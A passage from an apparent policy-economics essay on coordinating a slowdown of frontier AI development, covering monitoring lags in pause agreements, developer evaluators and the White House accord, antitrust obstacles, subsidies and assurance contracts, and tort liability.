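A detection lag that is short enough at the start of a pause may become too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why with a model of two countries that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. In the model, one country is six months behind the other, and installed computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause.

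If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. This is longer than its six-month lag because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, which runs out as the gap closes. If it waits two years before cheating, it has far more computing power and needs only 5.74 months. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to react.

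Monitoring has to supply the remaining deterrence. In the worked example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. Reaching 32 percent takes more monitoring when there is less time to discover the cheating. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

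| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, the countries would refuse to pay for the pause, even though they could still police it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower promises to match the leader's safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

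The dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs and on the assumption that even a temporary lead is worth a lot. The mechanism depends much less on those numbers. To apply it roughly to the running example, suppose discovery and response always take three months, and δ is that lag divided by the follower's catch-up time. Over two years, δ then rises from 0.25 to 0.52, and the threshold rises from 4 to 6.2. At a danger of 5, a pledge that held at first would fail after about 14 months.

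Companies have less time than these countries do, because leading US developers are closer together. For two developers with equal computing power, a three-month gap and no copying, the same model gives a catch-up time of 2.6 months at the start of a pause and 1.3 months a year later, so quarterly inspections would come too late. Drafters could require more frequent inspections as the pause goes on, or they could limit the installation of new chips, which would slow the fall in catch-up time but also raise the cost of delay.

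A threat to resume racing also has to be believable. In Gan's main scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader that discovers cheating early in the pause would do better to keep waiting than to race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating early on. The threat becomes credible after about six months, when safety research has made a race more survivable, but at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If a race would be very dangerous, the agreement may therefore need a different penalty for cheating.

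### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

As of December 2026, developers have started to create ways to check on each other, but they have not signed a joint pledge to slow. The plan Amodei published in September starts with outside evaluators who work inside each frontier company. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

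Evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the proposal a great idea and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in adopting it.

This access directly addresses the problem of hidden models, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives embedded evaluators as one way to shorten the lag. But δ falls only if the evaluators' findings reach rivals or someone else who can respond. A bank supervisor reports to a regulator with power over the bank, but an evaluator who finds that a developer has broken a pledge needs permission to say so promptly, which the developer's contract with the evaluator has to guarantee in advance.

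Other plans cover less of the hidden stage before a model's release. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI came close earlier in 2026 to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models. Such tests would reveal little about unreleased models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modeled on the US securities industry's self-regulatory organization. A company could still use a model internally for months before it was tested.

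Developers would also need a common measure of speed. In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed an industry standard based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). That would make developers easier to compare, but like pretraining loss, it doesn't capture the later stages of training.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 is broader but weaker. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump signed it too. Under its terms, each company will:

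- put robust internal controls in place
- work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work
- set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds protections against unintended system access.

The accord has no legal penalty for a company that breaks it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name somebody to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that its steps could become law later. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

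None of the reported terms requires anyone to slow down, so the accord does not change the threshold. External auditors could eventually help verify a pledge, but under the accord they would check safety controls, not the pace of research. On the same day, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development, so developers have little reason to expect it to help enforce a slowdown.

### When an agreed pause breaks antitrust law

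Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The difficulty comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a pledge between developers to stop building and releasing models looks a lot like one.

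*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to each other.

| Form of slowdown | Antitrust risk | Assurance for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | Little |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate | Some |
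| Developers sign a joint agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Most |
| A statute requires the pause | Largely gone | Depends on enforcement |

The arrangement with a shared auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output. The joint agreement is riskier because the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that would make it work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement between competitors. A conditional pledge, which binds each signatory because the others have signed, falls in the riskiest group.

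Small changes in a pledge's wording can matter legally. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project gets close to building human-level AI first, the company will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a promise to stop competing might count as a decision by one company. Assisting the other project presumably requires its consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

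A court might not accept safety as a defense, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Court saw this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that follows a failed safety test, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the transaction. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation, including class actions and suits by state attorneys general, and damages of three times the harm.

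Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. This is true of steps a company takes alone, such as delaying its own model or giving evaluators access, but two companies that agree to delay together might still need one.

### What legal protection would change

Legal risk works like a cost of signing. Suppose each developer thinks it has a 20 percent chance of losing a case over a pledge that did 5 units of harm to customers. With triple damages, the expected loss is 3. Developers face this loss only if the pledge takes effect, because there is no agreement to sue over until both have signed. The expected loss raises the threshold from 2 to 5. Limiting damages to the actual harm would cut the expected loss to 1 and the threshold to 3.

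Developers could respond by each slowing down without a written agreement and hoping the other does too. By the q formula, this is better than the risky contract only if each thinks the other is more than 62.5 percent likely to follow through. Antitrust risk can therefore lead developers who trust each other to slow down informally, while those who don't, and who most need a contract, keep racing.

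The two articles by Felstead cover several ways to reduce the risk:

- **New guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could explain when a pause gets the rule of reason.
- **A review in advance.** Developers can ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific proposal.
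- **A wider research law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research the rule of reason and limits damages to actual harm. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover pauses.
- **An exemption.** A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. Congress could write something similar for frontier AI risks.

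The first two are quicker because they don't need Congress, but federal enforcement policy does not bind state attorneys general. A statutory safe harbor, a rule that protects conduct meeting set conditions, would give developers more certainty. It would bring the threshold back toward 2 for a pledge that was already believable, but it would not address rivals that cheat or refuse to sign.

A mandate goes further. If a statute required developers to stop at specified capability levels, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. The statute would also bind a developer that puts the danger at 1 and would never sign a pledge. Amodei's late-November proposal works this way. According to InfoQ, developers would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models, and a regulator could extend the wait.

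A mandate requires lawmakers to choose the trigger. If they set it too low, they impose a delay when the danger is below 2 and nobody benefits. A US statute also leaves foreign developers free to race unless their own governments act. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Whether such agreements protect incumbents

Frontier AI companies have commercial reasons to want less competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A commenter quoted by InfoQ was harsher, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI want federal protection before they have to compete with Google, open-source models or China.

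The running example shows why this worry is reasonable. A joint slowdown could save the leaders money on training and let them charge more for existing models. If those benefits outweighed the losses from delay, d would be negative, and the leaders would sign a pledge even if AI posed no danger. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of a pledge that costs its signatories nothing. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. This argument makes a slowdown easier to accept, but it is also what a critic would expect an incumbent to say.

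Felstead agrees that the AI industry has problems with concentration and opposes any general exemption from antitrust law. The alternative is a narrow exception for pauses, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. The exception could apply only to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and require a time limit, public terms and outside review. It could also exclude any agreement on prices or the sale of existing models.

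A slowdown need not preserve the leaders' advantage. When firms pace each other in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader waits while the follower catches up. But the follower then has to slow as well, so a newcomer that would have overtaken the leaders is worse off. The objection that a slowdown protects the leaders is strongest for that newcomer, and safety conditions alone don't answer it.

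Outside review is also useful because the agreement that suits the firms best may not be the safest. In the same model, if firms are patient enough and the risk is low enough, they can take turns racing past the safe level and both earn more than they would by pacing.

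## Paying developers that slow

A government could pay developers to slow down even where antitrust law stops them from agreeing with each other to do so. The cost depends heavily on the conditions for payment. With two developers, the government could promise to compensate either one if it slows down and the other doesn't. This can lower the threshold for slowing down as much as paying every developer that slows, and it costs almost nothing if both slow.

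### When the payment falls due

Suppose a payer makes both developers one of these promises:

- *s* to any developer that slows, whatever its rival does
- *k* to a developer that slows while its rival races
- *m* to each developer if both slow

A developer at the threshold thinks its rival is as likely to slow as not. The payment *s* makes slowing more attractive whether or not the rival slows, so it counts twice in the formula. Each of the other two payments makes slowing more attractive in only one of those cases, so each counts once. The table shows the payments needed to lower the threshold from 10 to 6.

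| Who gets paid | Threshold θ\* | Amount needed | Total bill if both slow | Total bill if one slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer that slows | 10 − 2s | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Only one that slows alone | 10 − k | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both, if both slow | 10 − m | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Like the backstop of 3 described earlier, the payment *k* insures a developer against slowing alone, and neither developer receives it if both slow. Rewarding a joint slowdown instead would cost 8 every time it worked and would leave a developer that slows alone with its full loss.

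Insurance still costs the payer something, because noisy evidence sometimes leads one developer to slow and not the other. If their signals differ by about one unit, as before, this happens half the time at a danger of exactly 6, for an average payment of 2; about 15 percent of the time at 7, for an average of 0.6; and less than 1 percent of the time at 8, for an average of 0.02. A payer that had promised *s* would owe 4 at a danger of 8, and the same at 12, where both developers would have slowed without being paid.

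Economists have known about this kind of guarantee for decades. *Adoption externalities as public goods* (Dybvig and Spatt, 1983) studies choices where one person's adoption of something benefits others, and finds that government may have a role even when it makes no transfers in equilibrium. *Multiple Equilibria* (Dybvig, 2023), a Nobel lecture, gives the example of telephones. Nobody wants the first telephone, so a useful network may never start. If a government guarantees a minimum number of users, people buy telephones, the network reaches that number, and the guarantee costs nothing. An earlier paper by Jeffrey Rohlfs suggested a discount for early adopters, which costs money even when it succeeds. *The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) proposes a subsidy for climate measures that also costs the government nothing in equilibrium.

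The guarantee has to be believable and large enough. When the American bank Continental Illinois failed, many depositors with more than the insured limit rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators then covered most of them anyway. Dybvig points out that the regulators paid for full insurance but got only part of the benefit. If a government would end up rescuing a developer that had slowed alone, it should therefore promise to do so beforehand.

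### Charging for the cover

Free insurance covers every developer that slows, including those that hardly need it. *Intervention with Screening in Global Games* (Shen and Zou, 2018) proposes charging for it. In the paper's model, many investors decide whether to join a project that succeeds only if enough of them do. Any investor that joins can accept a subsidy and agree to pay a tax if the project succeeds. Confident investors decline because they expect to pay the tax, very pessimistic ones don't join the project, and only those in between accept. As investors' information about the project becomes more precise, this middle group shrinks toward nothing, and so does the cost of the subsidies.

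The same offer works in the running example. Suppose a developer that slows can buy cover that pays it 5 if its rival races and costs it 1 if both slow. The threshold is again 6. But a developer that is more than 83 percent sure that its rival will slow does better without the cover, so only developers with signals between 6 and about 7 buy it.

This limits moral hazard because the confident developers still bear their own losses and so have reason to keep them small. In Shen and Zou's model, a generous free guarantee gives every investor a reason to shirk.

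The insurance scheme requires the payer to observe who has joined the project. For AI, the payer would have to confirm that the claimant slowed down and that its rival didn't. Otherwise, a developer could profit by announcing a slowdown, collecting the money and racing in secret. Insurance therefore needs much the same monitoring as a pledge.

### Where insurance runs out

Insurance, like any backstop that covers only *c*, cannot lower the threshold below 5 (d + g), because it pays nothing if the rival slows. To change a developer's choice at a danger of 4, the payer has to reward the developer for slowing when its rival also slows.

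The cheapest way to reach a low threshold is to insure up to just under 5, then add a small payment for a joint slowdown. The table compares the costs when both developers slow.

| Target threshold | Pay any developer that slows | Pay only if both slow | Insure, then top up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 6 |

Offering more insurance may not let a payer avoid the top-up, because slowing alone becomes profitable once *k* exceeds *c*. Suppose *k* is 7 and the danger is only 1. A developer then gains 2 by slowing if its rival races, but it gains by racing if its rival slows. The likely result is that one slows and collects 7 while the other races, so the payer spends 7 and the danger remains. The same thing can happen at any danger below 5.

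Developers that can make a side deal can defraud the payer even if cover is below *c*. With k at 4 and a danger of 1, each loses 1 if both race. If A slows and claims while B races, A loses 2 and B gains 2. B can then give its gain to A, leaving both at zero, which is better than if both had raced. The developers gain from this whenever k exceeds c − g, which is 2 in the example. A payer that could not detect side deals would have to keep its cover at or below 2, and the threshold would fall only to 8.

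The payer also has to guess *c*. If it knows only that *c* is between 2.5 and 10, cover of 4 might be too much. Cover of 2.5 would avoid overpayment, and would lower the threshold to 7.5 if *c* is actually 5.

### Paying people who sign a pledge that fails

Insurance is much cheaper when it covers developers for signing a pledge to slow down than when it covers them for the slowdown itself. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a contract of this kind. An organizer asks a group of people to help pay for something that benefits them all, such as a dike. If enough people accept, each pays a set price and the organizer builds the dike. If too few accept, nobody pays, and the organizer gives a bonus to everyone who accepted.

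When the contract takes effect only if every member accepts, accepting is each member's best choice whatever the others do. If they all accept, each gets a dike worth more than they pay for it, and if anyone refuses, those who accepted get the bonus. A contract that needs only some of the members still lets the rest benefit from the dike without paying.

The binding pledge described earlier cost each developer 0.5 to sign and had a threshold of 3. If the payer gives a little over 0.5 to any developer that signs a pledge that then fails, signing becomes the best choice at any danger above 2.5, whatever the rival does. No amount of insurance against slowing alone could achieve this. The payment can be small because the pledge already protects a signatory from slowing alone, so it only has to cover the cost of signing.

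A larger bonus would attract insincere signatures. With a bonus of 2, a developer that put the danger at 1 would sign whenever it thought the pledge was more likely to fail than to take effect.

Tabarrok's result is also weaker when people's valuations of the project are private. If those valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the organizer sets the terms to maximize profit, a large group gets its project only about half the time. Developers' estimates of the danger are private too, so a bonus alone may not get them to sign a pledge.

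### What bonuses do in experiments

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested such bonuses on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each member. If the group reached the target, everyone received the benefit, including those who had given nothing. If it fell short, contributors got their money back and, in some versions, a bonus in proportion to their pledges.

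| Bonus if the project fails | Projects funded | Average bonus bill per project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 0 |
| 20%, for pledges at any time | 60.5% | 21.4 |
| 20%, for pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 12.8 |
| 10%, for pledges in the first minute | 49% | 8.8 |

Both 20 percent bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The difference between their success rates could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost much less. When the bonus was available throughout, people waited, and the typical group had only ten seconds left when it first reached the point where one more person could profitably complete the funding. A payer that wants developers to sign a pledge could therefore limit the bonus to those that sign by an early date.

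The bonuses cost an average of about 4 percent of the target, though in theory they would cost nothing. Every project was worth more to its group than it cost, but a third still failed even with the best bonus. Projects also succeeded less often as the sessions went on. However, participants in this experiment had a reason to let others pay, which was missing from the tests of global games described earlier.

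Offering a bonus may also signal that the organizer expects the project to succeed. According to *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), organizers with strong projects are more likely to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. A government that insured developers against slowing alone would similarly show that it expected them to slow together.

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups that had already failed to coordinate. In each group, four people played employees of a firm whose output depended on whoever worked least. Raising the reward for coordinating improved their results, but large increases helped no more than small ones. Once a group was working harder, lowering the reward again had little effect.

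The formula for θ\*, by contrast, implies that a payment of 0.5 to any developer that slows lowers the threshold to 9, and a payment of 2 lowers it to 6. If developers behaved like the people in this experiment, a modest, temporary payment might be enough to get them to slow together. But an employee in such a firm gains nothing by slacking while the others work hard, whereas developers do gain by racing if the danger is below 5. In that case, a joint slowdown would probably end when the payments did.

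### Whom to pay

A payer with little money may have to choose which developer to pay. In the unequal pair from earlier, A would lose 5 by slowing alone, B would lose 8, and both have a threshold of 11.3. Paying A 2 whenever it slows lowers the threshold for both to 9.0, while paying B the same amount lowers it only to 9.6, even though B has more to lose.

A is the better developer to pay because its decision depends less on what B does. Reassurance therefore has less effect on A, and persuading it to slow depends more on money. B's decision depends heavily on A's, so when A becomes more willing to slow, B does too.

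In the model of large groups in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012), subsidies cost least when they go to the participants whose actions matter most to others and who are least affected by what others do. The paper gives the example of shopping malls, which offer big rent discounts to well-known department stores. Such a store brings in customers for the smaller shops but does not depend much on them. Neither the size of a participant's costs nor the quality of its information affects who should get the subsidy.

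Every participant in their general model is small, but frontier AI developers are large. Still, the rule suggests looking for a developer whose restraint would remove much of the danger and whose business would survive falling behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, though, paying the leader would do nothing to stop the laggard.

### Rewards and penalties from rivals

Developers could also reward each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties in a model of a race between two teams. A safe team can give up some of its own speed either to reward a safe partner by speeding it up or to penalize an unsafe one by slowing it down. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, both teams would do better by being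 safe, but unsafe development tends to spread.

Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If a team gives up 0.5 in speed to add 1.5 to another team's, teams that give rewards can displace unsafe ones when the risk is above about 56 percent, instead of 78. Penalties can work even if they slow the punisher as much as the target, and a strong enough penalty resolves the dilemma at risks as low as 33 percent.

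As in the earlier model of pledges, penalties can do harm when the risk is below 33 percent, because they deter developers from taking risks that are worth taking. Rewards don't do this harm, so Han and colleagues favor rewards when the risk is unclear and penalties when it is clearly high. In the running example, a penalty that forced developers to slow at a danger of 1 would leave everyone worse off, whereas a developer could turn down a modest reward.

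In this model, a safe team that accepts rewards but never gives any does better than one that gives them, so teams that give rewards remain rare. This weakness supports using an outside payer.

### Money, computing power or a share of profits

The 2020 model rewards developers with extra speed, which would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. Paying them in computing power has the same problem, because a developer that received more chips for pausing could develop AI faster afterward, and its rivals would know that. Paying in money mostly avoids this. The payer could restrict the chips to safety research or to serving existing customers, but someone would then have to check what the developer was running on them.

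Developers that slow could receive a share of their rivals' later profits, which would need no public money. If a developer that raced alone had to give 2 of its gains to the one that slowed, the threshold would fall from 10 to 6, the same as under the earlier rule that holds a rival back. Unlike outside insurance, this also reduces the gain from racing alone, so it works when the danger is 4. But the developers would have to agree before either knew who would race, and a court might see a profit-sharing contract between competitors as ordinary collusion.

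Governments are the most natural source of money, since the public benefits from a slowdown without bearing the developers' costs. A private insurer could offer cover, though it would have no past claims on which to base its price. The developers could also pay into a fund themselves.

Compensating developers for a delay would take large sums. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If those agreements ran evenly over five years, which is only a guess, they would cost about $2 billion a week, or $12 billion over six weeks. This is a rough proxy for the cost of a six-week delay. It could be too high, because a developer that pauses training can still use its chips to serve customers, or too low, because it leaves out lost profits.

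Setting *d* at $12 billion makes each unit in the running example worth $6 billion. To bring the threshold down to 6 for a six-week slowdown by two such developers:

- paying each developer that slows would cost $24 billion
- paying only for a joint slowdown would cost $48 billion
- insurance would cost almost nothing if it worked, but the insurer would need $24 billion available in case one developer slowed alone

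The first of these would cost about $200 billion for a one-year slowdown. Only a large government could credibly promise to pay that much, and a developer might still doubt that the next government would honor the promise.

### How the ozone treaty paid for cooperation

Countries have paid other countries to give up a profitable technology before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries, including China and India, saw little reason to give up cheap refrigerants that richer countries had used for decades. In 1990, the treaty's members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes.

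The fund began with $160 million for three years and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves spending, so neither side can decide alone what counts as an extra cost.

The fund resembles *s* because it pays each eligible country that complies. But the treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that stay out, which reduces the gain from refusing. Combining payments with restrictions saves money. In the running example, paying 1 to any developer that slows and taking 2 from the gain of racing alone brings the threshold to 6. If both developers slow, the payments total 2, compared with 4 for payments alone. The combination also makes slowing the better choice at any danger above 2 for a developer that is sure its rival will slow.

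The fund had an easier task than anyone paying AI developers to slow down would. Engineers could estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, and the factory still made refrigerators afterward. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that is safer and nearly as profitable. The fund has also spent only a few billion dollars over more than three decades, roughly a hundredth of the estimated value of Anthropic's compute agreements.

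### Threats, newcomers and lost leads

A developer that wants the payment *s* has a reason to look as if it will race. Suppose it privately puts the danger at 12, a level at which it would slow without being paid. Admitting this could cost it 2, so it may play down the danger and announce ambitious plans. Its rivals also hear this and become less confident that it will slow. Insurance gives it less reason to bluff, because it can collect only by slowing while a rival races, and it still loses money if the cover is less than *c*. But it can exaggerate its likely losses to get more cover.

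Payments could also attract companies that would not otherwise have joined the race. With *s* at 2, paying five developers costs 10 instead of 4, and any company that can buy enough chips to look dangerous could claim payment. The Multilateral Fund faced a similar problem and decided not to pay for converting factory capacity that companies installed after July 1995. Whoever pays AI developers could likewise cover only those that were near the frontier on a date before the payments were announced. This would stop companies from entering the race just to collect, but the payer would need some other way to restrain later entrants, since they would not be paid to slow.

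The objection that money cannot replace a lost lead is harder to answer. If a company mainly wants profits, enough money will compensate it. But some developers say they need to stay at the frontier to make AI safer, and they might not accept any sum for falling behind. For such a developer, *k* has to be worth 5 in terms of what it wants, which may mean holding its rival back instead of paying the developer.

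Insurance is also weaker when the danger is extreme, because it pays out only if the race continues. Gan's scenario for three labs assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe under racing. If money is worthless after a catastrophe and the payer waits for the outcome before paying, cover of 4 is worth only 1 to a developer deciding whether to slow, and the threshold falls only to 9 instead of 6. Paying as soon as a developer slows would preserve some of the cover's value, but the payer would have less time to check that the slowdown was real.

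## Using liability to make racing cost more

Insuring developers against being the only ones to slow down cannot bring the threshold below 5, and paying them to slow down can take a lot of public money. Liability can lower the threshold further at little public cost, because developers that race pay for the resulting harm. The relevant law is mostly tort law, the rules for when someone who harms another person owes compensation.

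Suppose courts charge every developer that raced a fraction λ of the danger θ. (Here λ stands only for this fraction.) The charge changes the even-odds calculation as follows:

1. If the rival slows, the gain from slowing rather than racing is θ − d − g + λθ.
2. If the rival races, the gain is λθ − c.
3. At even odds, the two add up to zero when θ(1 + 2λ) = d + g + c.

The threshold is therefore **θ\* = (d + g + c)/(1 + 2λ)**, or 10/(1 + 2λ) in the running example. A charge of half the danger (λ = 0.5) lowers it to 5. Lowering it to 2, where a joint slowdown first becomes worthwhile for the pair, takes a charge of twice the danger (λ = 2). That charge is less extreme than it looks, because θ counts only a developer's own loss and the public could lose many times more.

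A developer that races owes the charge whatever its rival does. Liability therefore reduces both the temptation to race while the rival slows and the fear of slowing while the rival races, whereas insurance reduces only the fear. At a danger of 4, a developer that races while its rival slows now loses 3 instead of 1, so it does better to slow too and lose 2. At a danger of 8, a developer that slows while its rival races used to lose 5 more than if it had also raced, and now loses only 1 more.

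Once the danger θ exceeds c/λ, which is 10 here, slowing down is worthwhile even for a developer that is certain its rival will race. The original game had to assume that such a threshold existed. Even a weak liability rule creates one, and with λ = 0.1 the threshold is 50.

These figures assume that a racing developer pays the same whether or not its rival raced too. If courts instead ordered a single payment of θ and two racing developers split it, the threshold would be 4.

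Each developer also calculates the charge it expects from its own estimate of the danger. A developer that estimates the danger at 1 expects to pay only 0.5 and still races.

### How the charge gets weaker

| Who pays after a disaster | Threshold θ\* | Racing tempts a developer sure of its rival below | The charge makes slowing alone worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5 | No level |
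| Each developer that raced pays 0.5θ | 5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Both developers pay 0.5θ, even if one slowed | 6.67 | 3.3 | No level |
| Each developer that raced pays 0.5θ, up to 1 | 8 | 4 | No level |

A developer that slowed might have to pay for its rival's disaster if a court decided that the developer's earlier models or published research had contributed. If its rival raced, it would then owe the same whether it slowed or raced. The charge would still reduce the temptation to race while the rival slowed, but not the fear of slowing alone. The formula becomes 10/(1 + λ), or 6.67.

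In the last row, the developer cannot pay the full charge. If W is the most it expects to pay, the threshold is 10 − 2W. When W is 1, the threshold is 8 whether λ is 0.5 or 50, so raising the damages has no effect. W has to reach 2.5 before the threshold falls to 5.

If no court or no claimant survives the disaster, the charge disappears and the threshold returns to 10. A small chance of being sued gives only a little protection. If courts would still be working after only one disaster in five, a nominal λ of 0.5 is effectively 0.1, and the threshold falls only to 8.3.

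Courts may be able to hold only one of the two developers liable, perhaps because the other is abroad. The threshold for both is then 6.67, by the earlier rule for unequal pairs. Charging one developer achieves two thirds of the reduction that charging both would, because the other knows its rival has become more likely to slow. But the developer that courts can't reach will still race at any danger below 5.

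### Defendants too poor to pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what it owes. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might spend too little on its safety.

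Even a wealthy AI developer can have a small W, because W is an expected payment. A developer with assets worth 10 units and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster expects to pay at most 1 unit. The disaster could also destroy much of the company's value before anybody sued.

Shavell considers remedies including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Another is to extend liability to other parties, such as a parent company, that have money and some control over the risk. For AI, the liable parties could include major investors, who might then press a developer to slow down.

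### Carelessness and "everyone was racing"

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays no matter how careful it was.

Suppose an accident would do 100 of harm, and a precaution costing 5 cuts its probability from 15 to 5 percent. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the damages a company expects to pay by a tenth of its assets, so the company gains from buying it only if its assets exceed 50. Under negligence, the precaution removes all liability, so a company with assets above about 33 will buy it. This is why Shavell finds that limited assets reduce safety less under negligence than under strict liability.

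His model treats care as effort rather than spending. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if care costs money, strict liability leads companies to take more care than a negligence rule does. Money a company spends on care is money it might otherwise lose in a lawsuit, so care is effectively cheaper. Much AI safety work costs money, so it isn't clear which rule would lead developers to take more care.

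Strict liability has a clearer advantage in discouraging the risky activity itself. In the example, the project costs society 10 even with the precaution, because the precaution costs 5 and the remaining 5 percent chance of 100 in harm adds another 5. A company with enough assets to pay for the harm counts all 10 under strict liability, but under negligence it counts only the 5 it spends on the precaution. For an AI developer, racing is closer to a risky activity than to a missing precaution. A court might ask whether the developer tested and secured its model, but is less likely to ask whether it should have trained the model six months later.

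Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be a poor framework for harm that AI agents cause to third parties if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under negligence, a developer that raced but took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, and the threshold would stay at 10.

Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do, so a developer could defend itself by showing that everyone was racing. If that defense worked, a developer would be liable only if it raced while its rival slowed. The threshold would be 6.67, and a developer that expected its rival to race would have no legal reason to slow.

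Courts can reject the defense that a company followed industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm. Like most tugs at the time, theirs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A jury might accept the industry's habits more readily in an AI case, because radios were cheap and falling months behind a rival is expensive.

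### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed changes to the law meant to solve two problems, that carelessness is hard to prove and that some disasters would be too large to compensate. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that US law requires proof of negligence and allows too little in punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation.

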